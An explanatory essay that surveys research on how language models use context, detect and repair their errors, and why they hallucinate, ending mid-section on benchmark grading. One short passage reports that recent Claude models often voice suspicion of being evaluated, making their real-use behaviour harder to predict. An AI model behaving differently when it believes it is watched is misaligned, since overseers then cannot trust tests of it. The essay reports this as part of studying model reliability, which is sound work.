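# Can today's language models perceive context and correct their own errors, and what limits them?

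## How a language model reads context and where it could catch an error

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Chatbots, coding assistants and agents (programs in which a model takes actions over many steps) all run on such networks. As of early December 2026, the newest are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026); GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, described in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*; and Google's Gemini 4 family. People now give these systems tasks that last hours or days, and the results depend heavily on whether the model uses the information it already has and corrects its errors. Researchers disagree about how reliable either ability is, and even more about what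 causes the failures.

### Tokens, attention and the context window

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design from which nearly all later large language models descend, and used a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for translation between English and German. The model uses the tokens so far to compute how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. The program running the model picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a reply of a few hundred words takes several hundred runs.

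A language model cannot erase what it has already written. If it writes a wrong figure, the model can only retract the figure in later text, unless outside software discards the output and starts again.

Attention is the part of the network that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. For each token the network computes three lists of numbers, the query, the key and the value. Roughly, the query encodes what the current position needs, the key what a token offers for matching, and the value what it passes on. Multiplying the current query $q$ with the key $k_i$ of token $i$, and dividing by the square root of the key's length $d_k$, yields a score $s_i$. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights, and the output is the weighted average of the values $v_i$:

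$$s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

For the three tokens "the", "cat", "sat", the scores at "sat" might be 0, 2 and 1 (invented numbers). Their exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. If the values were the single numbers 1, 5 and 2, the output would be about 3.9, with most of it coming from "cat". Real values are long lists of numbers, and the network repeats this calculation many times. The 2017 model had eight attention "heads" side by side in each of its layers. Later tokens get a score of minus infinity, which makes their weight zero, so each position uses only itself and the tokens before it.

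Attention weights are never negative and always sum to one. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) points out that the network therefore cannot lower all of them at once, even when no token is very relevant. The network also compares every token with every earlier one, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

The context window is the text, measured in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* likens it to a "working memory", separate from the training data. The window has to hold the developer's standing instructions, every earlier message, documents, images, tool results, and the reply in progress. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a million tokens for Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of the current model. That is about 2,500 pages, based on the page's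 estimate of about 500 pages per 200,000 tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, of which input can fill at most 922,000.

These figures measure how much text fits in the window, not how well the model uses it. Anthropic warns in its documentation that accuracy and recall decline as the token count grows, an effect known as context rot. When the window fills up, the usual remedy is compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary, though some chat interfaces drop the oldest messages instead. Either way, the model can no longer attend to details that were lost.

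### Training, reasoning models and harnesses

Developers set a model's behaviour in stages. In pre-training, they adjust the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its computations, to raise the probability it assigns to each next token in a huge body of text. The penalty for each token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigned to it. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Most of the model's factual knowledge comes from this stage and ends at a cutoff date, which is 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra.

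After pre-training, a language model simply continues text, and may well continue a question with more questions. Instruction tuning then trains it on requests paired with good replies, often followed by training on people's preferences between two replies. The next stage is reinforcement learning on checkable answers, in which the model attempts mathematics problems or programming tasks, a program checks the results, and training makes the token sequences that led to a right answer more probable. This stage scores the outcome, whereas pre-training scored each token against an existing text.

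Ordinary use then leaves the parameters unchanged. If a user corrects a model during a conversation, the correction exists only as tokens in the context window and is lost when those tokens are removed.

A reasoning model is trained with reinforcement learning to write out its working before it answers. The working is made of ordinary tokens, so the model can attend to it and flag a mistake ("wait, that is wrong") before the user sees an answer. OpenAI lets developers choose among five levels of effort for GPT-6 Astra, from "low" to "max". According to Anthropic, its newer large models keep the working from previous turns in the context window by default, while the software serving older ones removes it. When a user asks one of these older models to recheck an answer, the model can see the answer but not the steps that led to it.

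The harness is the software that feeds messages to the model, runs tools and manages the context. The model produces only text. When that text is a request to run a program or search the web, the harness carries it out and places the result in the context window. The tools that OpenAI lists for GPT-6 Astra include web search, a code interpreter, a command shell and control of a computer. Harnesses can also run many copies of a model together. Mediasat describes an Anthropic engineer's experiment in which Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 "subagents" that wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days, producing a prototype operating system that boots on a laptop.

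It is hard to divide the credit for something like that between model and harness, and the division changes from one model to the next. Anthropic reports that its earlier models struggled to play Pokémon FireRed even with extra helper tools, whereas Claude Fable 5 finished it from raw screenshots with a minimal harness. At least for this game, the newer model needed less help from software.

### Detection, localisation and repair

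*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) divides error correction into three tasks: judging whether a solution contains an error (detection), identifying the first wrong step (localisation), and producing a new solution that ends in the right answer (correction, or repair).

Suppose a school buys 14 boxes of 12 pencils and hands out 50. How many pencils remain? A model writes:

1. 14 × 12 = 158.
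2. 158 − 50 = 108.
3. So 108 pencils remain.

The product should be 168 and the answer 118. Detection here means concluding that something in these lines is wrong. A quick look is not enough, because 108 is a plausible number of pencils and 158 ends in the right digit, but redoing the multiplication as 120 + 48 reveals the error. Localisation means identifying line 1 as the source. Line 2 also contains a wrong number, but its subtraction is correct, so a model that picks line 2 will redo the subtraction and get 108 again. Repair means replacing 158 with 168 and carrying the change through to 118. If a model corrects line 1 but not the last line, its final answer is still wrong.

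A model can also arrive at 118 without any of this, by solving the problem again and happening to get it right. Li suggests that some models correct themselves by chance in this way. So a higher score after the request "check your work" doesn't alone show that the model detected an error.

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions from PaLM 2, a Google model of the time, and marked the first wrong step in each solution that had one. In one solution, the model was sorting four words into alphabetical order and left out "hypochlorite" at step four. The team then asked five models to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, and was right 53% of the time. Human annotators without special expertise worked on four of the five kinds of task and agreed with one another almost perfectly.

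To test repair, Tyen and colleagues told PaLM 2 where its mistake was and had it rewrite the solution from that step on. This corrected 18% to 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when the location was random. They concluded that finding mistakes was the main bottleneck. That seems fair as a comparison, but more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong even when the model was told the location, though the rewriting method was deliberately simple. All these models are long obsolete, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The experimental design is still useful for distinguishing a model that overlooks its mistakes from one that cannot fix them.

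The source of the signal matters as much as the job it helps with. In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its own answer without new information. Li's test prompt for this gives the model only the problem and the old solution, and asks it to verify the solution. External feedback is a signal from outside the model, such as a search result, a test result or a person's reply. A calculator that returns 168 for line 1 both detects and locates the error, while a teacher who says only "wrong" detects it but leaves the model to locate and correct it. Review by a second copy of the same model is still close to intrinsic self-correction if the copy has no new information, but running the code gives it external feedback.

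Experiments on self-correction have sometimes included outside help without making that clear. Tyen and colleagues note that Reflexion and RCI, two early self-correction methods, used the known right answer to decide when to stop revising. This kept the model from changing answers that were already right, which users can't do when they don't know the answer themselves. For this reason, *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) does not treat gains from outside signals as proof that a model can recognise its own mistakes. The same caution applies to advertising. In *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic promises a model that "questions and verifies its own work" and tests its code as it goes. Running a test provides external feedback, so the promise could be fully true of a model that is poor at intrinsic self-correction.

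*Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, in Communications of the ACM, distinguishes methods that correct errors during training, while the model is generating an answer, and after the answer is complete. Only the last two are available to someone using a deployed model. A reasoning model can correct an error as it works through a problem, and a finished answer can be corrected in a later turn of the conversation or after a check by the harness.

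### What "perceiving context" and "reliably" mean

A model can be good at using a long input and bad at following a conversation, or the reverse. Using a long input means finding and combining information in the context window, such as a clause on page 900 of a contract that changes the meaning of one on page 12. Following a conversation means keeping track of what the participants have settled and what has since changed. If a user sets a budget of 500 euros, the model should not recommend a 900-euro laptop ten messages later. OpenAI claims a similar ability for GPT-6 Astra, which it says fills routine gaps in its instructions from context and otherwise asks focused questions.

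Recognising the situation, for instance whether a request is real or part of a test, is different again. Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news report on the November release, relays Anthropic's statement that Fable 5.2 and its less restricted twin Mythos 5.2 express suspicion that they are being evaluated more often than any other recent Anthropic model. Anthropic adds that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The length of a model's context window doesn't determine whether such a suspicion is correct.

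The word "reliably" is vague without a success rate. If a system succeeds on each task with probability $p$, and the tasks are independent, it succeeds on $n$ in a row with probability $p^n$. At 90% per task, it gets through ten tasks without a failure only about a third of the time ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$). To get through ten with 90% probability, it would need to succeed on each with roughly 99% probability. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because a 90% score could also come from a system that always fails on the same tenth of tasks. Such a system is much easier to work around than one that fails at random, once its users know which tasks it fails.

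Self-correction changes $p$, and not always upwards. Let $c$ be the share of wrong answers that a round of checking mends and $b$ the share of right answers that it spoils. The new success rate is

$$p' = p(1-b) + (1-p)c$$

The more accurate a model already is, the fewer false alarms a correction method can raise without lowering that accuracy, because the model has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to spoil. On a task about tracking objects as they change hands, Tyen and colleagues' method corrected 44% of wrong answers and spoiled 7% of right ones. A model that started at 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, while one that started at 99% would fall to 92.8%.

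Researchers who agree on all of this still disagree about what causes the limits. Some attribute them to the architecture, arguing that attention and token-by-token writing restrict what a model can take in and what it can retract. Others attribute them to training and scale, and expect the failures to diminish as developers build larger models and train them on the right things. Still others think it is a mistake to judge the model on its own, because the feedback and tools around it determine whether an error gets caught.

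## The view that the limits come from the architecture

The best-known defender of this view is Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and left Meta in late 2025 to co-found AMI Labs, a company developing a different kind of AI. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports an April 2026 talk in which he complained that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their own actions. He called the industry's bet on language models reaching human-level intelligence "complete BS". French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reports that, at the RAISE Summit the same year, he described language models as "completely useless" for real signals such as industrial video. LeCun has a commercial stake, since AMI Labs has raised over a billion dollars for its alternative, but he made the same arguments while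 still at Meta.

LeCun explains his reasons at more length in an interview, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). He says language models lack a world model, a component that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the resulting state. A system with a world model could try out several actions internally and pick the best one before acting. LeCun says that "there's no search in a pure LLM", so developers have to train it for every situation it may meet, even though people ask an endless variety of questions. If he is right, a language model cannot catch a bad step before taking it, because nothing inside the model predicts the step's result.

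Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, focuses more on whether models can keep track of a situation. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, a 2025 essay, he argues that language models cannot build a model of the world and keep it up to date. His main example is chess, where a player has to know where the pieces are now as well as which moves usually follow which. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) quotes his complaint that people tell these models not to hallucinate "and they hallucinate anyway". LeCun wants networks that learn abstract representations and make predictions with them, while Marcus, as The Decoder notes, wants to combine neural networks with older AI methods based on explicit symbols and rules. His 2026 conference paper with Belle is titled *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*.

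These positions are broad, and neither man's talks prove much by themselves. A calculation by LeCun, several theorems about transformers, and two experiments that people often cite alongside them make the case more precise.

### The compounding argument

LeCun's most quoted argument is about writing one token at a time. Let $e$ be the probability that any given token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then

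$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With $e = 0.001$, the probability of a correct answer is 37% at 1,000 tokens and 0.005% at 10,000. Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that this probability halves roughly every $0.69/e$ tokens, which is about 70 tokens for an error rate of 1% and about 700 for 0.1%. To get a 10,000-token answer right nine times out of ten, a model could produce only about one fatal token in 95,000. Better training lowers $e$, but LeCun says in his original post, which the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, that it cannot eliminate the problem. In his slides for a September 2025 seminar, which PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes, he calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

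The algebra is correct. The conclusion depends on two assumptions, that errors are independent of one another and that the model cannot undo them.

LeCun himself calls independence "a very strong assumption" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. If errors cluster in certain answers, more answers are entirely right than the formula predicts for the same number of bad tokens. Miranda adds that the formula keeps $e$ constant from the first token to the last. A constant $e$ is doubtful for a program or a proof, where a few choices carry most of the risk and determine much of the remaining text. A longer answer doesn't necessarily contain more of those choices.

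The assumption that errors are permanent matters more here. If the model that wrote 14 × 12 = 158 in the pencil problem later writes "wait, that should be 168" and ends with 118, most people would count the answer as correct. The token that began the wrong product therefore didn't take the output outside the set of correct answers, because a correct continuation still existed. On this reading, $e$ is the probability of an error that the model never repairs. But the dispute is about how often models repair their errors, so the formula can't settle it until someone measures $e$.

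It is easy to add recovery to the arithmetic. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, did so three years before Miranda's post. Suppose a model on the right track goes wrong with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, and a model on the wrong track gets back with probability $c$. The probability $s_n$ of being on track after $n$ steps is

$$s_n = (1-\epsilon)\,s_{n-1} + c\,(1-s_{n-1})$$

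This levels off at $c/(c+\epsilon)$ instead of falling to zero. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $c = 0.01$, it settles at 91%, however long the task. If $c$ is 0.0001, it settles at 9%. The long-run result depends on the ratio of the recovery rate $c$ to the error rate $\epsilon$, so a model with a fairly high error rate can still do well if it recovers quickly.

Dziri and colleagues used this result to support the pessimistic side. In their proof, $c$ is an upper limit on the chance of recovering from an error. They argue that it is far smaller than $\epsilon$, because a model calculating from a wrong value would reach the right one only by luck. That is reasonable for a model that calculates straight through, but much less obvious for a reasoning model that goes back and redoes a line, or for a model whose harness runs a test after each change. Miranda proposes comparing the two formulas on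 systems that have a verifier, but reports no results. Studies of long tasks, which come later, give some idea of which formula fits better.

Some people also defend the compounding argument by saying that a wrong token moves the text away from anything in the training data, which makes further errors more likely. A commenter in the forum discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* objects that unfamiliar text needn't be incoherent or false. That seems logically right, but it doesn't show how often the text does go wrong in practice.

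### What a model can compute before it writes anything

LeCun also argues on the podcast that a language model spends the same amount of computation on every token, whether the question is easy, hard or impossible. The network has a fixed number of layers, and the text passes through each of them once per token. If the model has to answer immediately, it can't use more computation on a harder question. Mathematicians have taken this argument much further.

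Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and then swaps pairs of cups many times. A person can find the ball by following the swaps one at a time, however many there are. A transformer that has read the list of swaps and must name the cup in its next token has only as many layers to work out the answer for a thousand swaps as for ten.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) starts from earlier proofs that a transformer answering immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, given a reasonable number of gates and the ability to take majority votes. Such circuits can do many operations in parallel but few in sequence. Most theorists believe the cup problem lies outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer can immediately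 give the correct answer for every number of swaps, whatever its parameters.

Written working changes this, because each token the model writes becomes input for the next one. The model can note the ball's position after every swap and continue from the note. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this adds, depending on how the number of written steps grows with the input length $n$:

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve | Example |
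|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Cannot follow the ball through any number of swaps |
| About $\log n$ | Only problems solvable with a very small (logarithmic) memory | Still cannot tell whether a route exists through any map of one-way streets |
| About $n$ | All problems that need only a fixed number of states, and some others | Can follow the ball |
| About $n^2$ | More again | Can tell whether the route exists |
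| Any power of $n$ | Exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time | Can solve all of the above |

The entries with "cannot" depend on standard conjectures. For an input of $n$ = 1,000,000 tokens, $\log n$ is about 20, so a few words of working hardly help, while a long record helps a lot. Later results are consistent with this. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) places essentially all known results for transformers without written working inside TC⁰, and adds that transformers with unlimited working can simulate any Turing machine, the standard idealised computer. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) recounts a similar finding that, in networks with finite precision, written working lets a fixed number of layers solve serial problems that would otherwise need ever more layers.

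Both the positive and the negative theorems have limited implications for real models. The positive results show that suitable parameters exist in an idealised transformer whose attention spreads evenly over the tokens it selects and ignores all others. They don't show that training finds those parameters, or that a real model can write a million steps without an error. Merrill and Sabharwal consider a polynomial number of steps probably impractical for a large model. The negative results concern perfect performance at every length, so a model could still be nearly always right at the lengths people use. They also apply only to a model that answers with few or no intermediate steps, so the TC⁰ bound doesn't explain why a reasoning model fails to correct itself.

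The results do matter in practice for checking answers. If a model sees a list of a thousand swaps and the bare answer "cup three", and must reply yes or no at once, it has to solve the original problem again. If it also sees the ball's position after every swap, it only has to compare each line with the one before, and a network of fixed depth can make all those comparisons in parallel. So for problems of this kind, a model can in principle judge an answer at once only if it sees the working. Older Anthropic models that lose their working between turns have only the bare answer to check.

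Other theorems concern combining facts. Suppose a text lists every employee's manager and then the city where each manager works. To answer where Ana's manager works, the model has to find the manager before it knows which entry it needs in the second list. Peng and colleagues proved in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) that a single transformer layer cannot do this reliably once the lists are long enough. The proof compares the layer to people who each hold part of the input and may exchange only short messages, and shows that the layer cannot pass on enough bits to answer the question.

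Real models have dozens of layers, so little about them follows from this result alone. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends it to $L$ layers by making the chain of lookups longer. Each layer counts as one round of messages, with a size of $2Hdp$ bits for $H$ attention heads, $d$ dimensions and $p$ bits of precision. Adding or widening layers therefore raises the limit but doesn't remove it. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) proves a similar limit for a single layer of a state-space model, which carries a running summary of the text instead of comparing all tokens. Replacing attention with this design would therefore not solve the composition problem.

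Peng and colleagues show that written working can also solve repeated composition, but only if its length grows at least with the square root of the problem's size. For a problem with a million entries, that minimum is around a thousand tokens, ignoring constant factors, which is not much for a reasoning model. They call results like theirs "mere warnings", but add that in other areas of computing, practical difficulties often start at fairly small sizes.

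The composition problem was introduced partly to explain hallucination, but that explanation goes well beyond the proof. The theorem shows that a layer will sometimes compute the wrong answer, such as the wrong city. To hallucinate, the model must also present that answer as fact, and the proof doesn't rule out the model replying that it isn't sure.

### Attention dilution

The remaining theoretical argument concerns long inputs. Because attention weights add up to one, every additional token takes a little weight from the rest. If one token's score is higher by $\Delta$ than the scores of $n$ equal rivals, its weight is

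$$w = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + n}$$

where $e$ is now the constant 2.718. With a lead of 10, $e^{\Delta}$ is about 22,000. The token gets 96% of the weight among 1,000 rivals but only 2% among a million. What reaches the next layer is then almost entirely an average of irrelevant tokens.

A larger lead would compensate, but Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that the lead cannot grow forever. A model has a finite vocabulary, so the numbers that enter the network lie within fixed bounds. Each layer either applies a continuous function to those numbers or averages them, and both operations keep them within bounds. Attention scores therefore have a minimum and a maximum. If these differ by $\delta$, no token among $n$ can have a weight above $e^{\delta}/n$, which goes to zero as the text grows. The paper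 also proved that these shrinking weights eventually cause wrong outputs on some inputs.

How long the text has to be depends very steeply on $\delta$. Veličković and colleagues fed about 4,000 tokens of program code to two small Google models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, and measured the gap in every attention head. The average was 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger. With a gap of that size, one token among 4,000 can get at most about 7% of a head's weight. But the sharpest head in Gemma 2B had a gap of 14.8, enough in principle for one token to hold 72% of the weight among a million. The sharpest in Gemma 7B had a gap of 32.7, enough for one token to hold nearly all of it. These percentages are upper limits, because the gap is measured from the highest score to the lowest rather than to the second highest. Still, they make it hard to argue from the theorem alone that today's context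 windows are too long for attention. Many heads may also work without singling out one token.

A lemma in *Sessa* (2026) shows that attention stays sharp only if the top token's lead in score grows with the logarithm of the number of rival tokens. To keep 90% of the weight on one token, a lead of 9.2 is enough among 1,000 rivals and 16.1 among a million. A network can produce larger leads by scaling up its queries and keys. But Veličković and colleagues argue that this requires large parameters, which encourage overfitting and make the wrong token more likely to get the top score.

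They also tested dilution in practice by training a network with a single attention head to pick out the largest item in sets of up to 16, then giving it bigger sets. Its accuracy was 98.6% with 16 items, 89.7% with 128, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. Sharpening the softmax whenever attention became too spread out raised the last figure only to 14.0%. But the largest set was about a thousand times bigger than any the network had trained on. A developer who wants a model to handle a million tokens can include very long texts in its training, so the experiment is mainly evidence about how models handle inputs far larger than those they trained on, and weaker evidence about context windows in general.

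The proof by Veličković and colleagues applies to softmax attention, and they don't claim that neural networks in general can't handle long inputs. Its assumptions exclude attention that picks a single token, looks only at nearby text or doesn't force the weights to sum to one, though they acknowledge that such designs have had less success at large scale. Measurements are needed to tell whether dilution also explains context rot, because other causes could produce the same decline.

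### Multiplication and logic puzzles

Defenders of the architectural view often cite *Faith and Fate* as direct evidence of failure. Dziri and colleagues chose three tasks that require many small steps: multiplying numbers of up to five digits, solving puzzles about which neighbour owns what, and choosing non-adjacent numbers from a list to get the highest possible sum. They represented each problem as a graph of its intermediate results, which let them see where an answer went wrong.

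GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and the ChatGPT of the time 55%. Accuracy fell towards zero on larger problems. To test whether the models had simply seen too few examples, researchers trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones. The same pattern held when the training examples showed every intermediate step of the calculation, and when the researchers continued training for 420,000 training steps, which cost $50,000.

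In the graphs, correct answers tended to involve chains of steps that had appeared often in the training data, which suggests that the models were matching familiar patterns instead of applying a general method. In one test of multiplying four-digit by two-digit numbers, 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one error in the working. Among wrong answers, steps that correctly processed an earlier mistake, like the subtraction 158 − 50 = 108 in the pencil problem, were usually more common than new mistakes.

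Dziri and colleagues conclude that transformers "could be inherently limited" on complex problems of this kind because they choose one next token after another. But their discussion of earlier theory also says that all three tasks belong to a class that transformers can express, given the right parameters. The expressivity theorems therefore don't explain why GPT-3 failed. Either training did not find the right parameters, or the model had a workable method and made mistakes while carrying it out. In this experiment, GPT-3 learned by imitating fixed examples. Unlike reasoning models, it never practised on new problems with a program checking the result. GPT-3's failure to generalise fits an explanation based on training at least as well as one based on architecture.

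### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Two years later, in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of $N$ disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^N - 1$ moves (255 for eight disks and 1,023 for ten), and a rule a few lines long generates all of them.

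The models handled small towers, but their accuracy collapsed at seven or eight disks. The first wrong move typically came around move 40 with eight disks and within about the first 100 moves with ten. Beyond the point of collapse, the models also wrote fewer tokens of working, even though the puzzles were harder. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a deeper limit on reasoning. Marcus welcomed the paper in *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*, writing that it had "all but" destroyed the popular belief that these models reason reliably.

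*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a quick reply from critics, argued that the test measured the ability to write out enormous lists. In its tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 were highly accurate when asked for a short program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks, and they needed fewer than 5,000 tokens. On output length, Shojaee and colleagues note that the failures occurred well within the context limits and that the first wrong move came early. They also removed towers of more than 12 disks from the experiment.

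Both sides are partly right. An error at move 40 of 255 cannot come from running out of output space, so the output limit doesn't explain the collapse at eight disks. But the program shows that the models had access to the general solution. It is only modest evidence of reasoning, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks and the critics describe their own test as preliminary. The models failed to execute a known procedure over hundreds of steps. People fail at that too, and usually use pencil and paper or a computer.

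*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) raises a separate problem with the River Crossing puzzle, where the task is to ferry a group across a river under restrictions on who may be together. Some of the starting positions had no solution. This discredits the scores for those positions but does not affect the Hanoi results. The paper also suggests that token counts fall because the models implicitly recognise that they can't finish and reduce their effort. If so, this would be a crude form of error awareness, though a drop in length is weak evidence for it.

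The puzzle results don't fit LeCun's compounding formula well. If the error rate per move were constant, the first mistake should come at roughly the same point with eight disks as with ten. The reported figures, about 40 and up to 100 moves, are rough, but they don't suggest a constant rate. Length alone is also a poor predictor of failure, because steps vary so much in difficulty. The *Comment* observes that models could make more than 100 correct Hanoi moves and still fail at puzzles with much shorter solutions, because each Hanoi move is trivial to work out while the other puzzles require a search through many possibilities.

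GPT-3 and GPT-4 are long obsolete, the models in the Hanoi dispute date from the first half of 2025, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of either set of tasks on the models of late 2026. The collapse at eight disks therefore doesn't show how Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would perform. Multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi also test little when a model has a code interpreter, as the program for 15 disks showed. In a debate with LeCun reported by The Decoder, Adam Brown of Google DeepMind pointed to a harder kind of task, saying that models had solved Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data. Brown sees no sign that progress from more data and computing power is levelling off.

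The prototype operating system that Fable 5.2's subagents wrote is also hard to reconcile with a fatal error every thousand tokens. LeCun could reply that the subagents were not working as a pure language model. He no longer counts a system as one if it generates candidates and rejects the bad ones, as copies of a model do when they test and review one another's code. On that definition, his claim about pure language models could be entirely correct and still have little bearing on the products users have.

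## The view that the limits come from training and scale

The rival view is that the models in these experiments failed because of their training. Pre-training rewards a network for predicting text, and people who write out solutions often omit the reflection and checking behind them, so the model sees few examples of checking. Later stages mostly reward correct final answers and give no reward for "I don't know". If this explains the failures, better data and rewards should remove them without a new architecture.

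### Why pre-training produces confident errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper, mostly by OpenAI researchers, explains such hallucinations by linking generating a statement to the easier task of judging whether a statement is valid. This explanation doesn't rely on attention or on writing one token at a time.

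Suppose the training text contains no errors at all. Now make a test in which half the items are valid statements from that text and half are plausible errors picked at random. A language model can take this test because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are $|E|$ possible errors, the model counts as accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above $1/|E|$, and as rejecting the rest. Kalai and colleagues prove that

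$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ is the share of test items it misjudges, and $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between how often the model's output lands above the $1/|E|$ threshold and how often the training text does.

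The proof adds up probabilities. If the model accepts a tenth of all possible errors, each accepted error has a probability above $1/|E|$, so together they make up at least 10% of what it generates. If a calibrated model instead rejects valid statements that make up a tenth of the training text, about a tenth of its output must also consist of statements with probabilities below that threshold. There are too few valid statements to fill that tenth at such low probabilities, so most of it consists of errors.

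A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so $|V|/|E|$ is about 0.5%. A model that misjudges 10% of the test items must generate errors at a rate of at least 19.5% minus $\delta$. Kalai and colleagues argue that pre-training keeps $\delta$ small, because a model with a large $\delta$ could lower its training penalty just by scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down.

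The test uses random errors, but in self-correction a model must find its own. By the same reasoning, a model that judged its answers only by how probable they seemed would accept the errors it was most likely to make. To catch those, it needs another way of checking, such as redoing a calculation.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has never seen. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often that happens using Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next one will be new. If a birdwatcher's 100 sightings include 20 species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a base model (one fresh from pre-training) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound subtracts corrections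 that, with 100 million training examples, reduce 20% to about 18%, before any allowance for $\delta$.

This bound holds for any algorithm that learns from those examples, so a larger network trained on the same data doesn't escape it. That counts against the view that scale alone will end hallucination. But the bound covers only arbitrary facts and well-calibrated base models. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that answers what it can from a database and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know", would never hallucinate. The theory also simplifies truth. In an earlier version of the framework, by Kalai and Vempala, a "fact" is any statement that the source of the training documents could contain. *Innovation* (2026) notes that a model trained on Wikipedia would then count as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement was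 true.

### Why grading rewards guessing

After pre-training, developers could teach a model to say that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep bluffing because of how the field grades them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth gives partial credit for abstaining, but may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

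Suppose a model is 30% confident in its best guess. Under right-or-wrong grading the guess has an expected score of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, and "I don't know" scores 0. If a wrong answer costs a point, the guess is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and abstaining is better. In general, a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ makes guessing worthwhile only for a model whose confidence is above $t$:

| Confidence needed, $t$ | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of a 30% guess | Better choice |
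|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (right-or-wrong grading) | 0 | +0.30 | Guess |
| 25% | 1/3 | +0.07 | Guess |
| 50% | 1 | −0.40 | Abstain |
| 75% | 3 | −1.80 | Abstain |
| 90% | 9 | −6.00 | Abstain |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

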